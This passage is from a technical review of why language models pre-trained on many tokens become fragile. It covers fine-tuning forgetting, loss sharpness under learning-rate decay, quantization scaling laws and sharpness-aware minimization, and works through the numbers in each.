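They then add a penalty for moving away from the starting point. When the penalty has the same weight as the fine-tuning loss, the feature in the example stops halfway, at 0.7. Forgetting falls from 0.36 to 0.09, so learning the feature is a net benefit again, but the network now has an error of 0.09 on the new task. They prove that, in general, a stronger penalty delays the inflection point and makes the fine-tuned network worse at its new task.

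The argument depends heavily on the misalignment assumption, which requires the new task to use every late feature much more strongly than pre-training did. If the new task did not use a feature (f = 0), fine-tuning would at worst erase it, and the extra pre-training would be wasted but not harmful. Teaching a chatbot to be polite, for example, probably doesn't use most of what the model learned late in pre-training. The theorems show one way catastrophic overtraining can happen, and they fit the noise experiments well, but they are weak evidence that it happens this way when developers fine-tune language models.

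### How the learning rate limits sharpness

Pre-training uses finite steps, which limit how sharp the loss can become. The reason is easiest to see with a single weight w and the loss ½hw², a parabola with curvature h and its minimum at zero. A gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh.

With η = 0.1 and h = 10, the multiplier is 0 and the weight lands on the minimum in one step. At h = 19 the multiplier is −0.9, so the weight overshoots the minimum but ends up slightly closer each time. At h = 21 the multiplier is −1.1, and the weight moves further away with every step. The weight diverges when h is greater than 2/η, which is 20 here.

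*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) showed that a neural network's sharpness tends to rise during training, which the paper calls progressive sharpening, until it reaches about 2/η. Past that value, the weights swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the sharpness hovers around 2/η, a state known as the edge of stability. According to *Self-Stabilization* (2022), sharpness rises because, for most of training, the changes that lower the loss also tend to increase sharpness.

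Learning-rate decay raises the limit on sharpness. When η falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the limit rises from 20 to 40. If the sharpness rises from the old limit to the new one, a move of 0.1 along the sharpest direction raises the loss by 0.2 instead of 0.1. Decaying η to zero removes the limit. A higher limit allows the sharpness to rise, but the rise takes further training, so a very short decay might have little effect.

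It is unclear how well this applies to language models. The 2021 experiments computed each step from the whole training set, whereas language-model training uses small random batches, goes through most of the text only once, and uses optimizers that adjust the step size for each weight. Rofin and colleagues, who rely on this explanation, acknowledge that there is no definitive proof that language models behave the same way.

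### Sharpness in released models

In April 2026, Rofin and colleagues measured how sharpness changed over the pre-training of five released language models. Calculating sharpness exactly takes too much computation for models with billions of parameters, so they added a tiny amount of random noise to the weights and measured how much the next-token predictions shifted, averaged over ten random draws. For a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, they also calculated sharpness exactly, and the two measures followed each other closely.

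Sharpness rose in all five models as the learning rate fell. The clearest evidence came from SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, because both used warmup-stable-decay schedules. Their sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the decay began. Forgetting in SmolLM3 jumped at the same point.

SmolLM3's constant phase covered about 3,400 tokens per parameter, more than OLMo-1B's entire run, with no visible increase in sharpness. If the number of tokens alone made models fragile, some increase should have been visible by then.

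This result has three limitations. The measure is itself a test of sensitivity to noise, much like the one Springer and colleagues used, so it shows when the fragility appears but doesn't separately confirm the cause. It also reflects the average curvature, whereas the edge-of-stability limit applies to the largest curvature. Finally, SmolLM3's data mix changed during the decay, which could have affected both sharpness and forgetting.

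Rofin and colleagues tried to test the cause directly. They took a SmolLM3 checkpoint from the constant phase and trained two copies for another 2,000 steps. They kept the learning rate constant for the first copy and lowered it to zero over the last 1,000 steps for the second. They expected only the second copy to become sharper, but the two curves were similar, and sharpness if anything fell slightly in both.

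They suspect that the run was too short, or that switching to a different set of web text disturbed it. The first explanation is plausible, since sharpness may not have had time to rise. At 2 million tokens per step, the decay covered 2 billion tokens, whereas SmolLM3's own decay covered about 1.1 trillion, over 500 times as many. Still, this was their only experiment that changed the schedule and nothing else, and it did not show the predicted effect, so their evidence remains correlational.

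### Why a lower fine-tuning rate forgets less

The learning rate also matters in fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH at several constant learning rates. They compared runs that had reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data. Every model lost some general ability, but runs with higher learning rates lost more.

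The cause seems to lie in the first fine-tuning steps. Rofin and colleagues measured the fine-tuning loss and the change in the model's internal activity at points along each of the first 100 steps. Going further along a step lowered the loss by less and less, while the internal change kept growing in proportion to the distance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small step lowers the loss by 0.10 and causes 1 unit of internal change, while a step twice as long lowers the loss by 0.15 and causes 2 units. Lowering the loss by 0.30 then takes three small steps, which cause 3 units of change, or two large steps, which cause 4. The larger steps reach the same loss in fewer updates but disturb more of what the model had learned.

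They then kept the fine-tuning rate fixed and used later, sharper checkpoints of the base model. As with a higher rate, each step overshot more easily and caused more internal change. A rate that suits an early checkpoint may therefore be too high for a late one, which would explain why longer pre-training does most harm when the best fine-tuning rate does not fall as pre-training continues.

Two models can fit the new data equally well and yet remember different amounts of what they learned before, because a large network can fit a small dataset in many ways and the learning rate influences which of them it finds. Rofin and colleagues illustrated this with a toy regression problem that had fewer examples than adjustable weights. Small and large learning rates both fitted the new data almost perfectly, but the large ones erased features that only the old task needed. The comparison on real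 models also measures fit by the loss on the training examples, so it does not show whether the models trained at low rates were equally good at answering new requests.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*. They found that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the decline in general ability while keeping performance on the target task comparable. It did not prevent the decline in every case, and none of the other methods they tried prevented it completely.

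Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) measured the trade-off in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on three tasks with 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size, and measured what it lost on nine kinds of general ability, from coding to refusing harmful requests. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for two ways of choosing the settings.

| New task | How they chose the settings | Gain on the new task | Average general loss |
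|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | Best score on the new task | 36.8 | 8.5 |
| Chemistry questions | Best balance of gain and loss | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Using software tools | Either | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| Bar exam questions | Either | 23.3 | 9.9 |

On the chemistry questions, gaining the last 2 points lowered general ability by about 7 points. A developer who measured only the new task would have chosen the worse settings without noticing. The trade-off was harsher on the bar exam, where keeping the general loss to 2 points cut the gain from 23.3 points to 7.3. The main findings also held for a 14-billion-parameter model, so the choice of learning rate still matters at twice the size. However, Joshi and colleagues did not vary the length of pre-training, so their results do not show how much of an overtrained model's extra forgetting a better learning rate would prevent.

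They also looked for warning signs of forgetting that a developer could monitor during fine-tuning. They tracked how far the weights moved, using several measures of distance, and found no noticeable difference between runs with catastrophic forgetting and runs without it. This counts against any explanation based on distance alone. Under the quadratic formula, the difference in forgetting would have to come from the curvature along the path. Alternatively, the weights may have moved too far for the formula to hold, as in the tests by Watts and colleagues.

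Joshi and colleagues found most of the damage in tests where the model has to write an answer, such as code or mathematics, while scores on multiple-choice tests stayed comparatively stable. Rofin and colleagues measured general ability only with multiple-choice questions, so they may have underestimated how much ability their models lost in practice.

Lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting only up to a point. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 6 million parameters on Spanish until all had reached the same loss. The benefit shrank as the rate fell, and eventually halving the rate doubled the number of steps without reducing forgetting further.

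### Tokens or schedule

Several experiments show that the pre-training learning rate affects fragility even when the amount of training is fixed. Watts and colleagues trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens each and varied only the peak rate. Models trained with higher peaks had lower curvature along the fine-tuning direction and forgot less, even when the peak was so high that the base model got worse. They also varied the length of the decay. Decaying the rate over the last 20% of the run gave the best base model, but decaying it over the last 5%, the shortest decay they tried, gave the best combination of learning and forgetting.

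Different learning rates also produce base models of different quality, which could confound the comparison. Marek and colleagues avoided this by pre-training their models at different rates until all had the same loss on English text. After learning Spanish equally well, the models pre-trained at higher rates had forgotten less English.

The best evidence that the number of training tokens matters still comes from the controlled runs by Springer and colleagues. Sensitivity grew with the token budget even though every run ended at a learning rate of zero.

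The objection that longer cosine runs spend more steps at low rates is still serious. In a cosine schedule that ends at zero, the learning rate is below a tenth of its peak for about the last 20% of the run, or about 0.8 billion tokens in their shortest run and 26 billion in their longest. If sharpness needs time to rise once the limit has lifted, it had over 30 times as long to do so in the longest run as in the shortest. The same objection applies to Watts and colleagues' finding that curvature grows with tokens, since they also used cosine schedules for that comparison.

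Research on image recognition suggests that the amount of data has its own effect on sharpness. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks* and later work mostly studied image-recognition networks. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that their sharpness rises more with larger training sets, even when the steps are so small that the learning rate does not limit it, and less with higher learning rates. However, these networks go through the same images many times, so a larger training set is not quite the same as a longer single pass through text.

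Training tends to sharpen the loss, and a high learning rate limits that sharpening, which would explain most of these results. On this view, most of the harm comes from tokens seen at a low learning rate. That would account for both SmolLM3's long flat phase and the steady growth in the cosine runs. This explanation is still a guess. In the linear network, each new feature adds some curvature whether or not the sharpest direction has reached its limit, so a model could slowly become more fragile even at a constant learning rate.

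To tell the two apart, researchers would have to fix the number of tokens in the decay phase and vary only the length of the constant phase before it. If models with longer constant phases were no more fragile, a developer could train a small model for as long as the budget allowed and only have to worry about the decay at the end.

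## Quantization damage as a function of tokens per parameter

Post-training quantization is a cleaner test of fragility than fine-tuning, because rounding a model's weights involves no new training data and no choice of learning rate. Researchers have used it to fit formulas for how damage depends on model size, training tokens and the number of bits kept.

### How rounding changes a model

A 4-bit weight is stored as a whole number from −8 to 7, and a 3-bit weight as one from −4 to 3. The simplest method divides the largest absolute value in a group of weights by the highest number available (7 or 3) to get a step size s. It then stores each weight w as the whole number nearest to w/s. When the model runs, it multiplies that number by s to approximate w.

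If the largest weight in a group of four is 0.70, the quantization step is 0.70/7 = 0.10 at 4 bits and 0.70/3 = 0.233 at 3 bits.

| Original weight | Stored at 4 bits | Restored | Stored at 3 bits | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.70 |
| −0.31 | −3 | −0.30 | −1 | −0.23 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

If all four inputs to these weights equal 1, the output is the sum of the weights, which is 0.55 originally, 0.50 at 4 bits and 0.70 at 3 bits. One unusually large weight increases the step size for every weight that shares it, so quantization tools often give each group of 128 weights its own step size.

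Most of the experiments below use GPTQ, a more careful method. It rounds some of the weights, then adjusts those not yet rounded so that each layer's output on a small sample of text changes as little as possible.

The rounding step depends on the largest weight, so if longer training widens the range of the weights, rounding errors grow even when the model is no more sensitive to them. Springer and colleagues avoided this in their noise experiments by basing the size of the noise on how widely the weights varied before training.

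Pre-training also creates some robustness to rounding. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) finds that rounding errors build up quickly from layer to layer in networks with random weights, but much more slowly in pretrained ones, largely because the new error in each layer tends to oppose the error coming in from the layer before. Since this cancelling develops during pre-training, it is unclear why further training should eventually increase the damage from quantization.

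### A law with tokens in the numerator

In November 2024, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed a formula for the loss that rounding adds:

added loss = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

D and N are again the numbers of training tokens and parameters, and P is the number of bits kept per weight. C, a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. More tokens increase the damage, while more parameters or more bits reduce it.

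They trained models with 30, 60, 110 and 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens of web text, reaching almost 900 tokens per parameter. The project took over 465 training runs, but many of those were for a separate study of low-precision training, where the training itself uses few bits. For the formula above, they trained models at 16 bits and then quantized them with GPTQ. The formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the added loss. They also checked predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, though the test they describe at that scale concerned low-precision training, not quantization after training.

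The appendix gives a = 0.507, b = 0.344 and c = 0.591. Doubling the tokens therefore raises the added loss by 42%, and doubling the parameters lowers it by 21%. Removing one bit multiplies the added loss by 5.4. This is close to what we would expect from the quadratic formula for forgetting, since going from 4 bits to 3 makes the quantization step 7/3 times as large, and the square of 7/3 is also about 5.4.

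If the exponents a and b were equal, the added loss would depend only on D/N, the number of tokens per parameter. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens would then have the same added loss as one with 10 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion. Kumar and colleagues call the exponents similar and treat the added loss as roughly a power of D/N.

That approximation is loose. With the fitted values, the larger model in this example suffers 46% more damage at the same number of tokens per parameter. For damage to stay constant as the model grows tenfold, the number of tokens can increase only 4.8-fold. Under this law, small models suffer more damage than large ones at a fixed number of tokens but slightly less at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, so the law doesn't support the idea that small models are fragile just because they are small. However, the fit covers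 only a sevenfold range of model sizes, so its exponents may not hold for models of practical size.

### The budget at which more data starts to hurt

Adding this damage to the usual formula for pre-training loss gives the loss of the quantized model:

L(D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

More data shrinks the third term and increases the fourth. The quantized model is at its best where the two effects balance, which is where the derivative with respect to D is zero:

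βB/D^(β+1) = aC × D^(a−1) × e^(−P/c) / N^b

Multiplying both sides by D turns this into a simpler condition:

β × (B/D^β) = a × (added loss)

The fitted β is 0.497, almost the same as a. More data therefore starts to hurt at about the point where the loss added by rounding equals the loss that unlimited data could still remove. Solving for D gives the critical token budget, the equivalent for quantization of the inflection point in fine-tuning:

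D_crit = (βB × N^b × e^(P/c) / (aC))^(1/(a+β))

Take a model with 1 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits. The appendix gives B = 18,060 and C = 0.0598.

- βB/(aC) is about 296,000.
- N^b is about 1,245.
- e^(P/c) is about 873.

Their product is 3.2 × 10¹¹. Because a + β is 1.003, the final power reduces it only slightly, to 295 billion tokens. The same calculation for other bit widths gives the following values.

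| Bits kept | Critical budget for 1 billion parameters | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55 billion | 55 |
| 4 | 295 billion | 295 |
| 5 | 1.6 trillion | 1,600 |
| 6 | 8.6 trillion | 8,600 |
| 8 | 250 trillion | 250,000 |

Past this point, the quantized model's loss rises slowly. With ten times the critical budget for 4-bit quantization, the original model's loss would be 0.025 lower and the quantized model's loss 0.054 higher, which corresponds to about 6% higher perplexity.

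These budgets are rough. Kumar and colleagues warn that the constants depend heavily on the architecture and training data. Their printed formula also omits fitted offsets inside the exponentials, and the offset for this term could change each budget by about a factor of three. The general pattern is more reliable. No realistic training run would reach the predicted limit at 8 bits, but many existing small models are past it at 3 or 4 bits.

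The turning point was observed as well as extrapolated. In the study's smallest models, which had the most tokens per parameter, the loss after quantization rose with more data. In the larger models, it was still falling at the largest budget, but more slowly than the loss before quantization.

This weakens part of the case for overtraining. Kumar and colleagues also used the law to minimise the quantized model's loss for a fixed amount of inference compute, ignoring the compute used in pre-training. Even then, the best number of training tokens was finite, because rounding would badly damage a model trained on too many.

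They found the same trend with plain rounding and with AWQ, another common quantization method. On the 30-million-parameter model, they also replaced the cosine learning-rate schedule with a linear decay, and the damage still grew with the number of training tokens. But under either schedule, a longer run also has more steps at low learning rates, so this check could not separate the effect of the tokens from that of the decay.

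### The same trend in Pythia checkpoints

Later the same month, Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, reported much the same trend in larger models. They used the Pythia models, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. They took six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and 20 checkpoints of each, up to 206 billion tokens. They stopped there because the later checkpoints had probably started on a second pass through the same text. The study includes more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints in total, and the main fit uses GPTQ at 2, 3 and 4 bits:

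added loss = 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

The exponent for tokens is nearly the same as the one Kumar and colleagues found, but the exponent for parameters is smaller. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a model ten times larger would have twice the quantization damage.

Ouyang and colleagues then estimated how many training tokens it would take for 4-bit quantization to add 0.2 to the loss, which raises perplexity by 22%.

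| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1,440 |
| 7 billion | 4.5 trillion | 640 |
| 70 billion | 17.3 trillion | 250 |
| 405 billion | 48.5 trillion | 120 |

They also predicted that quantization to 2 or 3 bits would severely damage models trained on 100 trillion tokens, a scale they expected developers to reach by 2025 or 2026. Their formula implies that even 4-bit quantization would add about 1.1 to the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on that many tokens, which would triple its perplexity.

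These predictions extrapolate almost 500-fold beyond the data, and they are sensitive to the fit. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the formula above gives a threshold of about 22 trillion tokens, less than half the figure in the table. Ouyang and colleagues also caution that modern models go through several stages of training, which could change how they respond to quantization.

A more basic problem, as with OLMo-1B, is that the checkpoints of each size come from a single run with a falling learning rate. Ouyang and colleagues observed that weights change a lot between early checkpoints and very little between late ones, and suggested that rounding pushes a late model's weights outside the narrow range in which they had recently been moving. That explanation fits whether the damage comes from more tokens or from a lower learning rate, because the learning rate largely determines how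 far weights move. Their formula also fitted finished Llama and Qwen models, which avoids the problem of unfinished runs, but those models differ in much more than their token counts.

### Released models with a long constant phase

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that the learning rate causes an effect that both laws model as an effect of data. They quantized hundreds of checkpoints from released models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and measured the increase in loss as a share of the original loss.

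In SmolLM3, the error rose quickly at the start of training, stayed roughly level for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, then climbed steeply once the rate began to fall. A 1.3-billion-parameter model from the OpenSci project, trained on 1 trillion tokens, showed the same steep climb. In the OLMo 2 models, the error grew gradually during a slow cosine decay of the learning rate, then sharply during a short, steep linear decay. Accuracy on 12 benchmarks followed a similar pattern in SmolLM3, though with more fluctuation.

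The pattern was less regular in Apertus-8B, where quantization error was large and fluctuated from the beginning, and in Amber-7B, where it rose sharply after a brief disturbance in training that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues could not explain. In both models, the error still increased as the learning rate fell.

To vary one factor at a time, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained a model with 160 million parameters at a constant learning rate, then decayed the rate in separate branches after 12, 28, 46, 64, 82 and 100 billion tokens. The budgets range from 75 to 625 tokens per parameter. All the branches ended with similar error, although the exponent from Kumar and colleagues predicts almost three times as much damage in the longest-trained branch as in the shortest.

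This is close to the experiment needed to separate the two causes of fragility, because it varies the length of the constant phase. If the longer branches also had longer decays, those decays would have added to the damage, so the lack of a trend would be even stronger evidence.

They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' comparison, training 70- and 160-million-parameter models at several token budgets with each kind of schedule.

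| Schedule | 70 million parameters | 160 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | error grows with tokens | error grows with tokens |
| Constant, then decay | error grows more slowly | error does not grow |

The cosine runs reproduced the original finding. Quantization did less damage to the runs with a constant phase, which could also reach a lower loss before quantization, so the improvement did not come from training a worse model. But the 70-million-parameter model still got slowly worse. At the same number of tokens, it had more than twice as many tokens per parameter as the larger model, so either its size or its higher ratio could be the cause.

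### Curvature during the decay

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also measured the curvature of the loss in their 160-million-parameter runs. The average curvature stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the learning rate fell, closely matching the quantization error. The largest curvature in any direction rose briefly during the constant phase too, but the other large curvatures stayed low until the decay. Because rounding disturbs the weights in many directions at once, this may explain why it did little extra harm at that stage.

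These runs provide some of the controlled evidence that Rofin and colleagues could not get from their short experiment with SmolLM3, but they do not prove that curvature causes the damage, because the decay also changes other things.

Quantization consistently did less damage to models trained at higher peak learning rates, even when two models had about the same loss beforehand. It moved the weights of these models further but raised their loss less, so a flatter loss landscape around the weights must have more than offset the larger move. The same benefit appeared in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained for 250 billion tokens at four different learning rates and then annealed for 50 billion.

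However, the learning rate at any one moment only partly explains the damage. In one comparison, a cosine schedule with a much higher peak led to less damage than a constant-then-decay schedule, even though the cosine schedule's rate had been falling for most of the run. Stronger weight decay also reduced the damage somewhat.

Quantization error kept changing after pre-training. In SmolLM3 at 3 bits, training on longer texts reduced it, an extra stage of training on reasoning increased it a lot, and SFT and preference training brought it down again. A formula based only on pre-training tokens would not account for these changes.

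### A collapse that does not start with the decay

*When Flat Minima Fail* (Armstrong, 2026) disputes that the decay is the main cause. Armstrong applied simple 4-bit rounding to all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-160M and found three phases. At first, the model improved and became easier to quantize. For about the next 70,000 steps, neither its perplexity nor the damage from rounding changed much. Finally, the gap between the original and the quantized model grew from 11% to 517%, while the original model's perplexity barely changed.

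According to Armstrong, this last phase began when the original model stopped improving, not when the learning rate began to fall. He concludes that the updates after that point are a more direct cause than the falling learning rate. If he is right, training should stop when a model stops improving, whatever the learning rate schedule.

The timing of the damage is weak evidence against learning-rate decay as the cause. A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate slowly at first, so if damage depends on reaching a low rate, it would be delayed. Armstrong's main observation also comes from a single small model, which probably trained on repeated text in the last third of its training.

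His result may still be compatible with the flat trend that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found. At about 2.1 million tokens per step, the plateau alone covers nearly 150 billion tokens, or over 900 per parameter. Their models of the same size were trained on 625 tokens per parameter, which may have been too few for the collapse to start.

### Quantization laws since 2025

Newer quantization laws mostly leave out the learning-rate schedule. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) presents its law alongside seven earlier ones, including the formula from Kumar and colleagues, and none of the eight has a term for the schedule. The new law describes models trained with few bits, so it doesn't replace the earlier formula for quantizing a finished model.

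One of the earlier laws gives a rough estimate of how much damage remains when a model can adapt to rounding. Quantization-aware training rounds the weights at every step, so the optimizer can find weights that still work after rounding. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, ran 268 experiments of this kind on models with 74 to 595 million parameters. Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion tokens increased the loss gap from 4-bit weights by 43% on average. The law for rounding after training predicts an increase of 221%.

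Most of the growth therefore seems to come from rounding weights that were trained without rounding, which fits a curvature-based explanation. The rest might reflect how much information 4-bit weights can hold. The exponents also imply that, at the same number of tokens per parameter, a model ten times larger has a 37% smaller gap. In the laws for rounding after training, the larger model has the bigger gap, so the relation between size and damage depends on the kind of quantization.

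In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the gap for a 145-million-parameter model with 4-bit weights and activations (the values passed between layers) stayed nearly constant over an eightfold range of peak learning rates. *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026) similarly finds that the best length for the decay was a third of the run at 16, 8 and 6 bits. Neither result contradicts Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, because these models adapted to rounding during training.

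Later work on rounding after training has mostly taken the effect of the decay as a starting point. In *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for an alternative to the decay. They found that averaging the weights of several checkpoints gave a 1.3-billion-parameter model lower perplexity after quantization than either of two decay schedules.

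### What remains of the original law

The formula from Kumar and colleagues still describes models trained with a cosine schedule, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reproduced its main trend in their own cosine runs. A developer who uses such a schedule and plans to quantize to 3 or 4 bits therefore has good reason to expect a critical budget. This budget could be a limit in practice, since developers of small models usually want both a long training run and few bits.

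The exponent for tokens reflects the learning-rate schedule as well as the amount of data. For a 160-million-parameter model, changing the schedule reduced the growth in damage from clearly visible to roughly zero. A developer who relied on a critical token budget calculated from cosine runs would therefore stop too early if the actual run had a long constant phase.

The same doubt applies to the cosine runs by Springer and colleagues. However, their longest runs reached about 4,300 tokens per parameter, while the controlled quantization runs at 160 million parameters stopped at 625. The slow worsening at 70 million parameters and the late collapse in Pythia-160M suggest that token count may matter more at higher ratios. LFM2.5-350M, at 80,000 tokens per parameter, is far outside the range of all these experiments.

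## Pre-training recipes that make a model less fragile

If high curvature makes a model fragile, a training recipe that lowers the curvature should protect it, even if the number of tokens stays the same. Several groups tested such recipes in 2026. Most of the recipes make the base model slightly worse, so a developer who chooses a recipe by base model quality would reject them.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

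Ordinary training looks for weights θ with a low loss. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights around which the loss stays low everywhere within a small distance ρ:

min_θ max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} L(θ + ε)

Here ε is a shift in the weights. The inner maximum is the loss after the most harmful shift of length ρ or less, and the goal of training is to minimize that loss.

In an invented example, one valley of the loss has a lowest point of 3.00 and a curvature of 40, and another has a lowest point of 3.10 and a curvature of 10. With ρ = 0.1, the quadratic approximation puts the worst nearby loss at 3.00 + ½ × 40 × 0.1² = 3.20 in the first valley and 3.15 in the second. The second valley is therefore better by SAM's measure, even though it is worse by the ordinary one.

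Finding the worst shift exactly would take too much computation, so each SAM update approximates it in two steps:

1. Calculate the gradient at the current weights and move a distance ρ uphill: ε = ρ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖.
2. Calculate the gradient again at θ + ε, then use it to update the original weights: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ε).

Every update needs two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the training compute.

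Watts and colleagues trained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on the same tokens, with and without SAM. All the runs used AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, but the SAM runs used it to compute each step from SAM's second gradient. They tuned the learning rates for plain AdamW and reused them for SAM, which if anything put SAM at a disadvantage.

The clearest result comes from the 60-million-parameter models trained on 192 billion tokens. At the same loss on the code used for fine-tuning, pre-training loss had risen by 0.5 in the AdamW model and by 0.1 in the SAM model, so SAM reduced forgetting by 80%. SAM helped least on the instruction data, Tülu-3, probably because that data is closest to the web text used in pre-training.

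SAM's advantage on code grew as the token budget rose from 12 to 192 billion. Watts and colleagues found that SAM models forgot less than AdamW models even at the same base loss, so slower learning under SAM doesn't explain the advantage. On code, music and mathematics data, the SAM models kept improving up to the largest budget, without the reversal seen under AdamW. SAM's extra compute doesn't explain this either, because using it to train AdamW models on more tokens past the reversal would have made the models worse.

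The SAM comparison is the most direct evidence so far that curvature causes fragility, because the tokens and the learning-rate schedule stayed the same. With SAM, the curvature along the fine-tuning direction was lower and rose more slowly as pre-training got longer. SAM also reduced the damage from random noise and 4-bit quantization. At 24 billion tokens, it cut the loss added by quantization from 0.14 to 0.08. But SAM may change more than a model's curvature, so the experiments do not rule out some other effect.

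Its benefit also added to that of elastic weight consolidation, a fine-tuning method that penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier training.

### SAM only at the end of pre-training

Since curvature rises most when the learning rate falls, SAM may be needed only then. Watts and colleagues trained 60-million-parameter models with AdamW while the learning rate was constant, then switched to SAM for the decay, which was the last 10% of the run. This kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the compute, instead of the 100% that SAM adds when used throughout.

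They then tried a similar recipe on OLMo-2-1B, starting from a checkpoint trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained one copy with AdamW and one with SAM for another 50 billion tokens while the learning rate fell. This last phase is little more than 1% of the total training, so doubling its compute added little to the total. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model scored slightly lower, averaging 42.9 on ten general tests against 43.2 for the AdamW model.

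With SAM, the average score fell 31% less after fine-tuning on MetaMath, 22% less on StackMathQA (both mathematics), and 35% less on Tülu-3. SAM did not help on MusicPile, a set of texts about music, although its benefit there had been among the largest in the small models. The experiments measured forgetting by loss on web text in the small models and by test scores in the larger one, which might explain part of the discrepancy. Watts and colleagues leave open which kinds of data benefit.

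Under 4-bit quantization, the SAM model lost 40% less than the AdamW model, with both losses measured from the AdamW model's original score. But most of that difference came from the mathematics test GSM8K.

| OLMo-2-1B | Average of ten tests | GSM8K | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 43.2 | 44.0 | 43.1 |
| SAM | 42.9 | 42.5 | 43.0 |
| AdamW, 4-bit | 38.9 | 21.6 | 40.8 |
| SAM, 4-bit | 40.6 | 35.2 | 41.2 |

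On the other nine tests, SAM reduced the damage by only 17%, so the 40% figure overstates its protection for most tasks. The large gain on GSM8K is still useful because that test requires a chain of correct steps, and small errors can add up to a wrong answer. These results come from one training run per optimizer.

SAM might be practical for the whole of pre-training if it needed less compute. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) reuse the previous step's gradient to calculate the uphill shift, so a run of T steps needs T + 1 gradients instead of 2T. They tested this on nanoGPT and Pythia-70M, so it is unclear how well it works on larger models.

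### Higher peak learning rates and shorter decays

A developer can also limit curvature through the learning rate, without extra compute. In the 60-million-parameter models of Watts and colleagues, the higher peak learning rates and shorter decays that reduced forgetting also reduced the damage from 4-bit quantization. A peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ gave the best base model, but quantization damage was still falling at 3 × 10⁻³, the highest peak they tried. Shortening the decay from 20% of the run to 10% also reduced the damage.

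These results complicate the evidence on training length. Watts and colleagues chose the peak learning rate for each token budget by base loss, and the best peak fell as the budget grew, from 10⁻³ at 200 tokens per parameter to 3 × 10⁻⁴ at 3,200 for the 60-million-parameter models. The longest-trained models therefore had the lowest peaks, and a low peak increases forgetting by itself. Some of the apparent effect of longer training in these runs is probably due to the lower learning rate. Developers who tune the learning rate in this usual way will get both effects when they train for longer.

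The same problem affects the comparison of model sizes at about 800 tokens per parameter. The peak learning rate was 3 × 10⁻³ for the smallest model and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the largest, so the comparison does not show how size alone affects fragility. Using the same rate for all three models would not have been a fair test either, because larger models usually need lower rates. SAM helped at every size, and more at 60 and 150 million parameters than at 20 million.

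### No learning-rate decay

Yano and colleagues left out learning-rate decay altogether. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters at a constant rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ after warmup, and compared them with models trained on cosine, linear and warmup-stable-decay schedules. Each of these schedules had two versions, one ending at zero and one at a tenth of the peak rate.

They also trained 1-billion-parameter models on 2 trillion tokens and put some through mid-training, an extra stage on selected data between pre-training and post-training. The table gives the difference between the model without decay and the best decayed model on each measure. Scores are average test results in points, and the tests differ between stages.

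| Parameters and training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Base loss | Score before SFT | Score after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 350 billion | 350 | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion, 500 billion | 63 | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion | 2,000 | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion plus 500 billion of mid-training | 2,500 | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The base model is considerably worse without decay. A loss increase of 0.127 means 14% higher perplexity. After SFT, the model without decay scored higher in all four cases, but the margins are small, especially the 0.3 points in the first row.

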